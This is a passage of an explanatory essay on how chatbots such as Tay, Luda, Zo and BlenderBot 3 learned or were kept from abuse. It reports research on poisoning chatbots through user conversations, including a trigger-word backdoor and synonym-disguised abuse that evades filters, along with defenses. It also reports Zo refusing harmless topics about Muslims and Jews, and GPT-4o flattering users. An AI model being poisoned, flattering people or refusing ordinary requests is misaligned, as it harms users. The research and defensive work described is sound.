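Companies can't get around these rules by treating private chats as public data. The Commission's July 2024 guide to using publicly available personal information for AI covers sources such as websites, blogs and broadcasts, but excludes conversations between private individuals, according to Shin & Kim's *개인정보보호위원회, ‘AI 개발서비스를 위한 공개된 개인정보 처리 안내서’ 배포* (2024).

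Starting March 9, 2027, a new exception will let companies, with the Commission's approval, develop or improve AI using lawfully collected personal information without pseudonymizing it, even if this is unrelated to the purpose for which the information was collected. A company will have to show that the development would be difficult with anonymized or pseudonymized data, as may happen with video or voice recordings. The project must also serve the public interest, benefit society, or protect the interests of the people in the data or of others, and the risk of unfairly harming the people in the data or others must be very low. The Commission can attach conditions and, in riskier cases, require a risk assessment before it decides.

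Park argued in 2021 that companies would need new legislation to use material such as chat messages, and this law partly meets that need. It wouldn't have made Luda lawful, because Scatter Lab had collected many of the messages unlawfully, including those of children. The company would also have had to persuade the Commission that a chatbot repeating couples' private messages to strangers posed very little risk to the couples.

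## What happens when abusive users are let into a chatbot's training data on purpose?

Scatter Lab planned to retrain Luda on its users' chats but suspended the service first, so nobody found out how the hostile chats would have affected the next version. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of batch retraining in a laboratory. The paper cites Tay as a real case of the problem, though nobody has established that it was one. Its experiment shows that a chatbot can learn abuse from some users and direct it at others.

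### How the experiment worked

The researchers used two chatbots that compose their own replies. One was BART, a language model with 140 million parameters (its adjustable numbers). They trained it for conversation on about 13,000 dialogues from websites for learners of English. The other was a version of Facebook's BlenderBot with 400 million parameters, which Facebook had trained on conversations selected for qualities such as empathy and knowledge.

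Hiring people to abuse a chatbot on this scale would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, so other chatbots played the users. Each conversation started with a line from a collection of friendly small talk and ran for ten turns. In a set share of the conversations, a program that wrote only toxic messages joined in. The researchers generated 24,000 conversations for each chatbot and retrained it once on a random half of the resulting examples. They did this five times with different random halves and averaged the results.

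The chatbots learned to imitate only the users' messages, because training a chatbot on its own replies would reinforce its mistakes. Suppose a chatbot remarks that it's sunny in Northtown and Ann answers, "People from Northtown are vermin." The chatbot is then retrained on an example in which Ann's sentence is the right response to a remark about the weather.

Weeks and colleagues then sent each retrained chatbot 1,000 ordinary queries and 1,000 toxic ones, and used a classifier to count the toxic replies. The toxic queries came from Reddit threads in which a toxic comment had drawn a toxic answer, so they were about as provocative as the researchers could make them. The classifier rarely labeled a non-toxic comment as toxic, but in a separate test it missed about a third of toxic comments, so the true rates are probably higher than the reported ones.

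### What the chatbots learned

The table gives the percentage of queries that drew a toxic reply when the abusive program was a chatbot trained on toxic Reddit comments.

| Abusive conversations | BART, ordinary queries | BART, toxic queries | BlenderBot, ordinary queries | BlenderBot, toxic queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 9.58 | 0.20 | 4.64 |
| 10% | 3.42 | 37.80 | 2.66 | 24.38 |
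| 30% | 21.98 | 60.52 | 7.60 | 40.06 |

When only 1% of the training conversations were abusive, BART became fifteen times as likely to answer a toxic query with a toxic reply, and BlenderBot eight times as likely. The effect on ordinary queries was so small that it is hard to measure. Out of 5,000 replies to these queries, BART gave six toxic ones (0.12%), compared with none after retraining on clean conversations, and BlenderBot gave ten, compared with two.

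A chatbot that rarely gives toxic replies will still produce many of them if it is popular. At a rate of 0.12%, about 115 of Tay's 96,000 tweets would have been toxic even if everyone had written to it politely.

When 30% of the training conversations were abusive, BART gave a toxic reply to more than a fifth of ordinary queries. BlenderBot did so about a third as often, and Weeks and colleagues suspect that its training on empathetic conversations protected it. That is plausible, but BlenderBot was also the larger model, and the researchers trained the two differently, adjusting BART sixteen times as often and in smaller steps. Finding out whether the empathetic conversations helped would require training the same model with and without them.

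The effect also depended on whether the abuse fitted the conversation. In another version of the experiment, the abusive program posted toxic tweets at random, whatever the conversation was about. At 30%, these tweets led BART to give toxic replies to only 1.52% of ordinary queries, compared with 21.98% when the abuse fitted the conversation. They still had a large effect on its replies to toxic queries, and at 1% they raised the rate of toxic replies to those queries to 13.78%, more than the fitting abuse did. A crowd of users who send a chatbot slurs may therefore mostly teach it to answer abuse with abuse. It would take a great deal of more relevant abuse to make a chatbot insult people unprovoked, as in the popular story of Tay.

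The researchers also tried to make the chatbots abusive only when a particular word came up. When they manipulated 10% of the training conversations, BART gave toxic replies to 75% of ordinary queries that contained the word and 1.3% of those that didn't. BlenderBot gave toxic replies to only 6.5% of queries with the word. A developer who tested the manipulated version of BART with everyday questions could easily miss the problem.

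The low rates in the top row aren't typical of all chatbots. For *Why So Toxic?* (2022), Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues sent comments from 4chan's /pol/ board to two public chatbots that nobody had deliberately poisoned, and about 8% of the replies were toxic. One of the two, a smaller BlenderBot with 90 million parameters, gave toxic replies to about 11% of the toxic comments and 7% of the others. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Weeks and colleagues, because the classifier and queries were different. But they show that a chatbot can be abusive to 4chan users without having learned it from them.

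### How few users it takes

Weeks and colleagues counted abusive conversations rather than abusive users, and a small group of users can supply a large share of the conversations. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's 1,000 users are abusive, and each abusive user sends 100 messages while everyone else sends 10. The 20 abusive users send 2,000 messages and the other 980 send 9,800, so the abusive users supply about 17% of the data.

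In general, if a fraction *p* of users are abusive and each sends *k* times as many messages as an ordinary user, their share of the data is

$$\frac{pk}{pk + (1-p)}$$

If conversations are all about the same length, the 17% falls between two of the levels Weeks and colleagues tested, 10% and 20%. At 20%, BART gave toxic replies to 12% of ordinary queries and BlenderBot to 5.6%.

If each abusive user supplies 10 times as much data as an ordinary user (*k* = 10), abusive users will supply 1% of the data when they are one in a thousand users, and 30% when they are about one in 24. Luda had about 820,000 users, so one in a thousand is about 820 people. That many could plausibly have come from the forums where users shared guides to abusing Luda.

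A developer can reduce this influence without judging whether any message is toxic by capping the number of messages it uses from each user. If the company in the example used at most ten messages from each user, the abusive 2% would supply only 2% of the data. The cap would also discard most of what the chatbot's most active friendly users wrote, and it wouldn't stop one person from opening many accounts. Weeks and colleagues didn't simulate individual users, so they couldn't test such a cap.

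### Filtering out the abuse

The obvious defense is to delete toxic messages before retraining, and at first this seems to work very well. When 30% of conversations were abusive, filtering the training data cut BART's rate of toxic replies from 21.98% to zero for ordinary queries and from 60.52% to 5.86% for toxic ones.

The remaining 5.86% is still nine times the rate without any abuse. The filter caught about 97% of the abusive messages, but if 30 of every 100 messages are toxic, one still gets through and makes up about 1.4% of the 71 that remain. In the experiment without a defense, a 1% share was enough to raise the rate after toxic queries to 9.58%.

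The filter also had an unusual advantage because Weeks and colleagues used the same classifier to select the abusive program's training comments, filter the data and measure the results. In practice, a company doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect. When the researchers trained a filter only on insults, it caught 70% of the messages meant for BART. Perspective, a widely used moderation tool from Google, caught only 17% of the abuse at its recommended setting, so the researchers had to make it much stricter.

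Then the researchers disguised the abuse by replacing words with synonyms until a classifier no longer detected it. With the training filter in place, BART now gave toxic replies to 8% of ordinary queries and 36.72% of toxic ones. A second filter, on the chatbot's output, lowered these rates to 1.7% and 18.24%. For each query, the program generated 20 possible replies and discarded the toxic ones, or sent the least toxic if all 20 were toxic.

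Weeks and colleagues also tried keeping the toxic messages in the training data but labeling them as toxic, then asking the chatbot for clean replies. This worked about as well as the training filter. Disguised abuse defeated it about as badly, because the labels came from the same classifier the filter used.

### Replacing the abuse

Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), from the same research group at Virginia Tech, assumed in *Optimus* that every classifier will miss some abuse. Their system, also called Optimus, can use any classifier to flag toxic replies in the training data. It replaces each flagged reply with a benign one, either a stock apology for not knowing what to say or a sympathetic answer that another language model writes for that conversation. The developer then trains the chatbot on the repaired data.

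Optimus then uses the flagged replies in a second round of training, as examples of what to avoid. The method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. It adjusts the chatbot to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_h,\,y_t)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

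Here *x* is the conversation so far, *y<sub>h</sub>* is the benign replacement and *y<sub>t</sub>* is the toxic reply. The chatbot gives a reply with probability *π*, and a frozen copy of it, made before this round of training, gives the same reply with probability *π*<sub>ref</sub>. Each fraction is how many times as likely the reply is now as it was before this training. The function *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and 𝔼 is the average over the flagged examples, *D*. The developer chooses *β*, and a smaller value lets the chatbot move further from the frozen copy.

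For example, suppose somebody asks about Northtown. The toxic reply is Ann's sentence about vermin, and the replacement is "I've never been. What's it like?" At the start, both fractions are 1, their logarithms are 0, and *σ* gives 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the replacement and halves that of Ann's sentence, then with *β* at 1, the expression in parentheses becomes log 4 and *σ* gives 0.8. Further training pushes this number toward 1. A filter would only have removed Ann's sentence from the data, whereas DPO makes the chatbot less likely to write it. Cheruvu and colleagues expect this effect to carry over to similar sentences that the classifier missed.

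Optimus was tested mainly on LLaMA-2-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In one test, 30% of the training examples contained offensive language. In the other, 10% contained replies that are harder to recognize as harmful, because they agree with a user's toxic remark, express a biased opinion, or ignore signs that a user is in danger. The table gives the percentage of toxic queries that drew a toxic reply. The ranges cover three classifiers and, where it applies, both kinds of replacement.

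| Training | Offensive language | Harder to recognize |
|---|---|---|
| No toxic examples | 8.8 | 13.1 |
| Toxic examples, no defense | 50.8 | 59.6 |
| Deleting flagged examples | 28.2–38.0 | 44.1–53.0 |
| Replacing flagged replies | 0.9–27.5 | 6.5–19.5 |
| Replacement and DPO | 0.2–15.4 | 3.0–9.7 |

Replacement did much better than deletion, and DPO improved the results further. Ordinary queries led to almost no toxic replies, even without a defense. This may be because many of the toxic examples were answers to toxic remarks, whereas Weeks and colleagues had inserted abuse into friendly conversations.

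Optimus roughly doubled the training time, from 1.22 to 2.49 hours in one test, not counting the time to write the replacements. It also made the chatbot somewhat worse at predicting what people had actually said.

To see how well Optimus works with poor classifiers, Cheruvu and colleagues reused the test with the less recognizable replies and made the classifier miss most examples of one kind. When it detected only 15% to 45% of the biased opinions, or of the replies that ignored danger, the overall rate of toxic replies stayed between 8.2% and 13.9%, close to the rate without any toxic examples. But the rate rose to 46% when the classifier detected only 15% of the replies that agreed with a toxic remark, and was still 28.3% when it detected 45% of them.

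Cheruvu and colleagues conclude that Optimus "can tolerate extreme biases" in a classifier, but the results for agreement don't support this. Agreement was the most common of the three kinds, so missing it raised the overall rate the most. A failure on either of the other two might not show in the overall rate. Agreement also matters in practice, as Luda's reply about women's rights showed.

Optimus did better when the classifier's misses weren't confined to one kind of toxic example. With full access to the classifier, the researchers found text they could add to the toxic examples to reduce the share it caught by 52 percentage points. The final toxicity rate was still only 7.9%, perhaps because the classifier continued to catch some examples of every kind.

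The researchers also repeated the BART experiment with disguised abuse. With the pair of filters, the chatbot gave toxic replies to 1.7% of ordinary queries and 18.08% of toxic ones. With Optimus, the rates were 0.02% and 0.64%. This is a large improvement, but the same group designed both the attack and the defense, and nobody else seems to have repeated the test. The group also tested a rival method, StarDSS, which scores the safety of each part of a reply during training. The rate of toxic replies with StarDSS was 54.3%, but training was so unstable that one run failed altogether, so the comparison may not have been fair.

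### Tests on newer models

None of these chatbots is much like Tay, which may have retrieved most of its replies from a database instead of composing them. BART and BlenderBot are also tiny compared with current chatbots, whose developers put much more work into preventing abusive replies. LLaMA-2-Chat is closer to a current chatbot, but it dates from 2023. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that retrains a leading model from 2025 or 2026 on conversations with abusive users and then tests it with ordinary users. Researchers have tested parts of this process on newer models, though mostly with other kinds of bad data.

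In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 answers that gave bad advice on a single subject. The bad behavior spread well beyond that subject. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Training the model beforehand to refuse harmful requests made little difference. The researchers traced the behavior partly to a pattern of activity inside the model that they called a "toxic persona". When they strengthened this pattern in the original GPT-4o, it misbehaved too.

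If abuse has a similar effect, a chatbot retrained on insults might also start giving dangerous advice, and a developer who tested it only for insults would miss that. But Wang and colleagues used mostly artificial data. When they trained models on human-written text, the damage spread widely only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. The damage was also easy to reverse. Training on about 200 good examples fully suppressed the bad behavior in a model they had trained on insecure code.

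In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) tested how much bad data a large model can take before its behavior changes. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers about coding, finance, health and law. Their graphs show noticeable moral damage only when more than 75% of the answers were incorrect, and none for coding. Yet in their conclusion they warn of a dramatic drop in safety at 10%. I would not rely on either figure as a safe limit, especially for abuse, which they didn't test.

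A toxicity filter can't catch harmful text that isn't toxic. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) reports that language models did worse on tests of cognitive ability and developed what it calls dark personality traits after further training on short, very popular Twitter posts. Attempts to repair the damage didn't fully succeed. The researchers chose the posts for their length and popularity, so many would presumably have passed a toxicity filter.

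Other researchers keep the toxic text but change how a model learns from it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen-2-7B on 24,000 persuasive and toxic Reddit replies. During training, they added to each example an instruction asking for a mean reply. This is meant to teach the model to be mean when asked, rather than in general. When they then left out the instruction, the model's replies were less harassing and slightly more persuasive than those of a model trained without it. Four of the five instructions they tried worked.

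Unlike filtering, this method doesn't require a classifier to find each toxic message. But developers have to know in advance what behavior they want to prevent, and early tests suggest that the protection weakens as training continues. Another problem is that most messages in a real training log would be friendly, and when Wichers and colleagues used the method on clean Reddit replies, the model became worse at following instructions.

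*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a more direct approach, which is to rewrite toxic text before training. This made several newer models less toxic, though rewriting can leave some hostility in place. In one example, the program removed a homophobic slur from an insult but kept the word "coward".

Some evidence also suggests that models need toxic text early in training. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of billion-parameter models from scratch, adding different amounts of text from 4chan. When 4chan supplied 10% of the text, the model scored 49.5 out of 100 for toxicity on one test, compared with 41.4 for a model trained only on clean text. The researchers then weakened the internal activity associated with toxicity in both models. The score of the model trained on 4chan text fell to 16.3, while the other model's fell only to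 36.3. This is apparently because a model trained on more abuse represents it more distinctly, so researchers can suppress it with less effect on everything else.

This doesn't mean developers should leave abuse in the conversations they use for retraining. Li and colleagues added abuse at the beginning and corrected the model afterwards. Batch retraining adds users' messages after developers have corrected the chatbot, so they would have to correct it again after every round.

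## How have later chatbots been kept from repeating abuse?

A company loses users if filtering makes its chatbot dull, a problem that hardly matters in a laboratory. Microsoft, Meta and Scatter Lab all faced this problem when they released new chatbots between 2016 and 2022, after Tay's public failure.

### Zo's forbidden subjects

Microsoft released Zo in December 2016, nine months after Tay, again with the persona of a teenage girl. Zo was at first available only on the messaging app Kik and, according to Wired UK's *Microsoft chatbot Zo is a censored version of Tay* (2016), only by invitation, whereas Tay had been open to everyone on Twitter from its first morning. eWeek reported that Zo was harder than Tay to trick into objectionable remarks.

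Microsoft's chatbot Zo avoided repeating abuse partly by refusing to discuss some subjects at all. Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin, who chatted with it on and off for more than a year, described these refusals in a July 2018 Quartz article, *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo answered "ugh, i hate that that's happening to you. what happened?" When she wrote that she got bullied for being Muslim, it answered "so i really have no interest in chatting about religion", or sent another stock refusal. It also refused to engage when she mentioned that a song had played at her bar mitzvah, but it chatted happily about going to church on Sunday. If she persisted with a forbidden subject, Zo left the conversation.

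A rule like this applies whenever a word appears, whatever the user means by it. Suppose one in 50 messages mentioning Muslims is hostile. Blocking the word then stops 49 harmless messages for every hostile one. Many of the harmless ones will come from Muslims, who have more reason than most people to mention their religion when they talk about their day. Stuart-Ulin noticed that nearly all the forbidden subjects matched those that trolls had raised with Tay. If Microsoft based the list on those subjects, it was trying to prevent abuse of Jews and Muslims but gave them a worse chatbot than it gave Christians.

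The rule also failed to stop some offensive replies. Entrepreneur reported that in 2017 Zo called the Qur'an "very violent". According to BuzzFeed, as quoted by Lifehacker Australia, this came after a question about health care, and Zo also gave an opinion on Osama bin Laden's capture when sent only his name. A question about health care is unlikely to contain a forbidden word, so a filter that checks only the user's message would let it through. Microsoft could have caught the reply by also checking Zo's own words for "Qur'an". Bin Laden's name should have been easier to catch, but perhaps nobody had added it to the list yet. Microsoft said it had corrected the errors.

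People can get around a list of blocked words by misspelling them. Song, Hong and colleagues, in *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform*, studied about 6.25 million pairs of messages from SimSimi, a commercial chatbot, and warned that many companies' automatic filters are vulnerable to this trick. A filter that blocks the term "bar mitzvah" will stop someone who innocently mentions one, because they have no reason to misspell it, but will miss a troll who does.

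Microsoft told Quartz that it used "checks and balances to protect her from exploitation", but declined to explain why "bar mitzvah" set off a refusal. After Quartz's questions, Zo began trying to change the subject when someone mentioned Jews or Arabs, though it still left the conversation if the user continued. Microsoft shut Zo down in stages during 2019.

Other companies had found less drastic protections. Pandorabots, which hosts chatbots, let its bots remember what a user told them within a conversation, but a person had to approve anything new before a bot could use it with everyone. Its chief executive, Lauren Kunze, said that 4chan users had organized several attempts to corrupt the company's chatbot Mitsuku, all of which failed. Human approval protects well against users teaching a bot abuse, but it requires staff and doesn't prevent hostile replies that the bot can already produce.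 Automat, another chatbot company, tried to distinguish angry customers from people who were swearing at its bots for fun. Meta's researchers later tried something similar on a much larger scale.

### BlenderBot 3 and its users

Meta released BlenderBot 3 on August 5, 2022, on a website open to adults in the United States. Most earlier research had used conversations in controlled settings. Meta said in its announcement that it wanted to see how the chatbot dealt with all kinds of people and to train later versions on what they wrote.

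*BlenderBot 3* describes a chatbot that used a classifier and a list of keywords to check both the user's message and its own draft reply. If either seemed unsafe, the chatbot changed the subject. It had prepared answers for a few topics, such as self-harm and covid.

These checks didn't prevent an embarrassing first week. Hearing (2022), in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*, reported that by Monday the chatbot had repeated stereotypes about Jews and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. On Tuesday, Fortune's David Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, reported that Meta was defending its decision to release the chatbot. Unlike Tay, BlenderBot 3 can't have learned these opinions from other users, because Meta never updated the model during conversations and planned to retrain it in batches instead. The replies must have come from text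 it was trained on before its release, web pages it looked up, or whatever the user had just typed.

Meta published much better evidence about its users than Microsoft or Scatter Lab did. In a small trial before the launch, paid raters judged 31% of users' messages to be bad and 42% of those, or about 13% of all users' messages, to be rude or inappropriate. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* covers 227,637 conversations from the launch to mid-November. In a sample of these, raters found 10.3% of users' messages inappropriate, compared with 1.1% of the chatbot's.

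The researchers estimated that about 30% of users were abusive or trying to trick the chatbot, but this figure depends on a loose definition. They counted a conversation as adversarial if the classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. An average conversation had 23 messages, so two flagged ones were enough. In these conversations, raters judged 54.5% of users' messages bad, but only 23% inappropriate. Many of the other bad messages ignored what the chatbot had just said or made no sense.

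The chatbot sent about 2.8 million messages in this period. If the raters' rate of 1.1% holds for all of them, roughly 30,000 were inappropriate. About 19,000 of these would have been in adversarial conversations, where the rate was 2.4%, and about 12,000 in the others, where it was 0.59%. Meta had reported at the launch that users flagged 0.16% of the chatbot's messages as rude or inappropriate. Flags are a poor measure, because users in the larger set flagged about a tenth as many messages as the raters objected to.

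The amount of abuse also depended on how people had heard of the chatbot. Users Meta had attracted with a small advertising campaign before the launch behaved much better than those who came after the press coverage, many of whom wanted to talk about divisive politics or Meta's chief executive. The researchers also found that giving the chatbot a friendly cartoon face helped start friendly conversations.

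### Finding the trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways to learn from a mixture of helpful users and trolls. Simulated users supplied messages labeled "safe" or "unsafe", and a program learned from these labels to classify new messages. The researchers didn't train a chatbot to talk. The training set had only 200 messages, about ten from each user. In the main test, half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

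With only helpful users, the program misclassified 4% of new messages. With trolls, it misclassified 31%. The best method for reducing this works as follows:

1. The program divides the messages into groups and trains a model on all but one of them.
2. The model predicts the labels in the remaining group. The program repeats this until it has a prediction for every message.
3. If a user's labels disagree with the predictions too often, the program discards everything from that user.
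4. It also discards single messages from the remaining users if their labels disagree with the predictions.

This brought the error rate down to 12%. Judging only single messages reduced it to 19%, and discarding only whole users reduced it to 23%. Removing every bad label perfectly would have reduced it to 8%. But only 54% of the examples the method removed were bad, so it also discarded a lot of useful data. When every user was helpful, it raised the error rate slightly, from 4% to 5%.

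Ju and colleagues also tried a gentler method, which gives each message a trust score:

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,g(x)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the probability the model assigns to the label that the user gave message *x*, and *g*(*x*) is the average of these probabilities for the same user's other messages. The researchers choose *α*, which sets how much the message itself counts, and discard messages that score below a threshold.

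For example, Ann and Ben both write "You know what people from Northtown are like" and label it safe. The model gives that label a probability of 0.4. Ann's other labels average 0.2, because she keeps marking insults as safe, while Ben's average 0.9. If *α* is 0.5, Ann's message scores 0.3 and Ben's 0.65. With a threshold of 0.5, the program discards Ann's message and keeps Ben's, although the two messages are identical. This method reduced the error rate to 15% and did no harm when all the users were helpful.

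None of the methods helped against what the researchers call "gaslight trolls", who send only hard-to-recognize abusive messages and label them all safe. Ordinary training had an error rate of 21% with these users. The four-step method raised it to 28%, and discarding whole users raised it to 38%.

This failure is worrying because real conversations are most like this case. People don't label their own messages, so a chatbot that learns by imitating them treats everything they write as acceptable. The researchers had some success with 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's users, where taking a user's other messages into account made it easier to find the bad ones. But that test used a classifier they had already trained on reliable data, and it is much harder to find trolls with a program that has to learn from them what abuse is.

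### Retraining BlenderBot 3

Meta's researchers then used the public conversations to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x. They first needed a classifier that could distinguish good replies from bad ones. One trained on about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from users was 80.7% accurate. Discarding reactions from untrustworthy users, using one of Ju and colleagues' methods, raised this only to 82%. A classifier trained on about 23,000 judgments by paid raters, about a quarter as many, reached 88.8%, and one trained on both sources reached 89.2%.

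The researchers compared training methods on a small version of the chatbot and used this classifier to score the results. When they trained it to imitate everything users had written, the share of good replies fell from 82.9% to 79%. Training it on the chatbot's own earlier replies worked better. The model learned to imitate the good replies, and training made each word in the bad replies less likely relative to another word the model might have used. If a bad reply began "People from Northtown are vermin", for instance, training might make "vermin" less likely than "friendly".

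The full-sized model's training data also excluded good replies from conversations with users who had written something unsafe. Paid raters judged 94.4% of the model's replies good after three rounds of training, compared with 85.3% before. Inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%.

These results show that a chatbot can improve by training on conversations with the public, even when many of the users are abusive. They don't show how well BlenderBot 3x responded to trolls, because the researchers selected test conversations only from those that seemed safe. Users of the live chatbot flagged 0.07% of the new version's replies as inappropriate and 0.15% of the old one's, but with only 957 conversations, the difference is a few replies.

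The BlenderBot models are now obsolete, but researchers have kept the idea of learning from users' reactions instead of copying their words. Two BlenderBot 3x researchers also worked on *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, which used a newer Meta model, Llama. When a user complained about an answer, the model rewrote it, and training favored the new version over the old one. This raised scores on two groups of tests by 23.4 and 17.7 points when bad rewrites were filtered out, but by only 2.5 and 3.3 points without the filter. The training also worked better with data from 1,268 people than with the same amount from ten. *WildReward* (2026) takes a similar approach, filtering logged conversations heavily and then sorting users' reactions into five categories, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction.

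### Luda's return

Scatter Lab officially launched Luda 2.0 on October 27, 2022, a year and nine months after suspending the original. Lee reports in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that three technical updates made its conversation more creative and realistic. Kim Jong-yoon had promised that the new Luda would say only sentences that weren't in its database.

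If Scatter Lab kept that promise, the new Luda couldn't send Sora's complaint about moths to a stranger just because it fitted the question. That would solve most of the privacy problem, although a model can still memorize a sentence from its training data. It does less to prevent hostility, because "They're disgusting" is just as hateful when the model composes it itself in reply to a user who asks why it dislikes lesbians.

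In 2021, Scatter Lab was developing a program to recognize prejudice in conversations and planned to let others use it, according to PC Gamer's *Even AIs can't help but turn into hateful jerks on Facebook*. The company also worked on an ethics checklist for chatbots. South Korea's science ministry reviewed its progress at a public forum in June 2022, according to Cha's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Forum*.

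The following year, Scatter Lab was one of the companies regulating themselves through the Korea Internet Self-Governance Organization (KISO), an industry body. KISO (2023) published what it described as the first chatbot-specific ethics guideline from a private organization. Its members apply the guideline voluntarily and base their own policies on it. Because the guideline is voluntary, it may help companies that already want to behave well, but it gives others little reason to change.

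Nobody outside Scatter Lab seems to have measured how often Luda 2.0 produced hostile replies. In *RICoTA*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) studied how people test a chatbot's limits, but they used conversations with the first Luda. They took the screenshots that Cho and colleagues had collected from a fan board in January 2021, dropped 30 that the labelers couldn't agree on, and transcribed the remaining 609. The table gives the user's purpose in each conversation, as judged by the original researchers.

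| Purpose | Conversations |
|---|---|
| No test, just chatting | 300 |
| Testing the technology | 109 |
| Seeing how Luda reacts to social issues | 70 |
| Treating Luda as a sexual object or "taming" it | 59 |
| Sexual harassment or hate speech | 51 |
| Trying to get personal information | 20 |

Choi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify the purpose of each conversation, and it was right 38% of the time. A program that always answered "no test" would have been right 49% of the time. GPT-4 tended to label conversations as tests when they weren't, and it often labeled attempts to draw Luda into hateful opinions as technical tests. The people who labeled the conversations disagreed with each other fairly often, so some of GPT-4's errors may be defensible.

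GPT-4 had an advantage that a chatbot wouldn't have: the researchers showed it the title of each forum post. In one conversation, a user asks Luda about its university, major and height. Luda saw only these questions, which any new friend might ask. GPT-4 also saw the title, which describes how the user got Luda to disclose its university and major, and that makes the questions look more like a test.

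The researchers tested only GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so a current model might do much better. But a chatbot that relied on judgments like GPT-4's would treat many friendly users as attackers, much as Zo did. Choi and colleagues likewise suggested that GPT-4's safeguards might be too cautious for natural conversation.

Scatter Lab's later products suggest that many people want fewer restrictions. Its platform Zeta, where users chat with AI characters, passed 2 million users within a year of launch. It is open to anyone aged 14 or over and most popular with people in their teens and twenties. An Asia Economy reporter tried it for *Mainly Used by Teens and Young Adults*, found profanity everywhere, and doubted that the service was healthy or safe.

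### What Microsoft changed after Tay

Microsoft's staff say that Tay changed how the company reviews all its AI products. In 2023 Sarah Bird, who ran engineering in its responsible AI department, called Tay "a very important learning experience" in an interview for CTech's *Bird’s eye view*. According to the article, Microsoft created the department because of Tay. It also founded a research group on the social effects of AI in 2016 and introduced an internal standard for responsible AI in 2019.

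Bird acknowledged that that standard required teams to make a system fair but gave them little idea how, and that they struggled to apply it. Microsoft later divided fairness into three goals. A system should work equally well for different groups, it should not allocate things such as credit unfairly, and it should not demean or stereotype people, which Tay did.

Microsoft also had a 20-page guide that its linguists used to classify hate speech. Bird's team turned it into instructions for GPT-4, which then scored conversations automatically. Bird said GPT-4 could label data almost as well as people. Its results with Luda's users were poor, but that task was much harder. Microsoft gave it detailed definitions and had it judge the content of a text, whereas Choi and colleagues gave it one line about each category and asked it to guess a stranger's motives.

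The new procedures didn't prevent problems when Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023. In long conversations, Bing told users it loved them, and in some cases it swore or used hate speech. Bird acknowledged that the technology "was not fully tested until it reached the users." Her team went through the examples people shared each day and adjusted the system. The public was still finding problems Microsoft's tests had missed, but the company could now correct many of them without withdrawing the product. This is Microsoft's account, and CTech doesn't include an outside assessment of the reviews.

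### What it costs to change the subject

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* provides the best measurement of the trade-off between filtering and conversation. The researchers took unsafe replies from BlenderBot 3's conversations and trained a small version of the chatbot to say something harmless instead: "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" They also tried replies that named the subject. Finally, they added harmless conversations and trained the chatbot not to give these refusals in them. They used classifiers to score the results.

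| Extra safety training | Good replies overall | Safe replies in the most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 59.8% |
| One stock refusal | 39.7% | 99.4% |
| Refusals that name the subject | 87.7% | 99.4% |
| The same, with examples of when not to refuse | 90.4% | 99.6% |

A single stock refusal made the chatbot almost perfectly safe but nearly useless, because it sent the refusal in harmless conversations too. Its usefulness recovered completely once the researchers also taught it when not to refuse. Much of what made Zo irritating was therefore avoidable, at least with the technology of 2023.

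A more precise filter takes more money and time to build. Microsoft could write a list of forbidden words with little effort, but the list's flaws mostly affected Zo's Jewish and Muslim users. Meta paid for thousands of human judgments and several rounds of training. Scatter Lab gave up the database that had made the first Luda so fluent and had no official version of Luda on the market for 21 months.

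Some errors are hard to avoid even with a precise filter. Stuart-Ulin points out that "We're all Jews here" is a friendly remark and "They're all Jews here" may be an anti-Semitic one. People also disagree about what is rude. According to The Decoder's report on *BlenderBot 3*, Meta's researchers suspected that they could eliminate complaints only by adapting the chatbot to each user. But a chatbot adapted this way could tell racist jokes to a user who enjoys them, since that user would presumably never complain.

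The averages in the table can also hide unfair treatment of a small group. Suppose 1% of messages mention Islam and a chatbot always refuses to answer them. Its overall score would fall by at most one percentage point, and its developers might not notice. They could find the problem by sending the same sentence with and without the word "Muslim", as Stuart-Ulin did.

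## Can users change a chatbot through ratings or through posts it reads?

In 2025, two widely used chatbots began behaving worse within three months of each other, although nobody had taught them any phrases. OpenAI's GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, began flattering people, partly because of how users had rated earlier answers. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X. xAI blamed instructions that made Grok adopt the tone of the posts it was reading.

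### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

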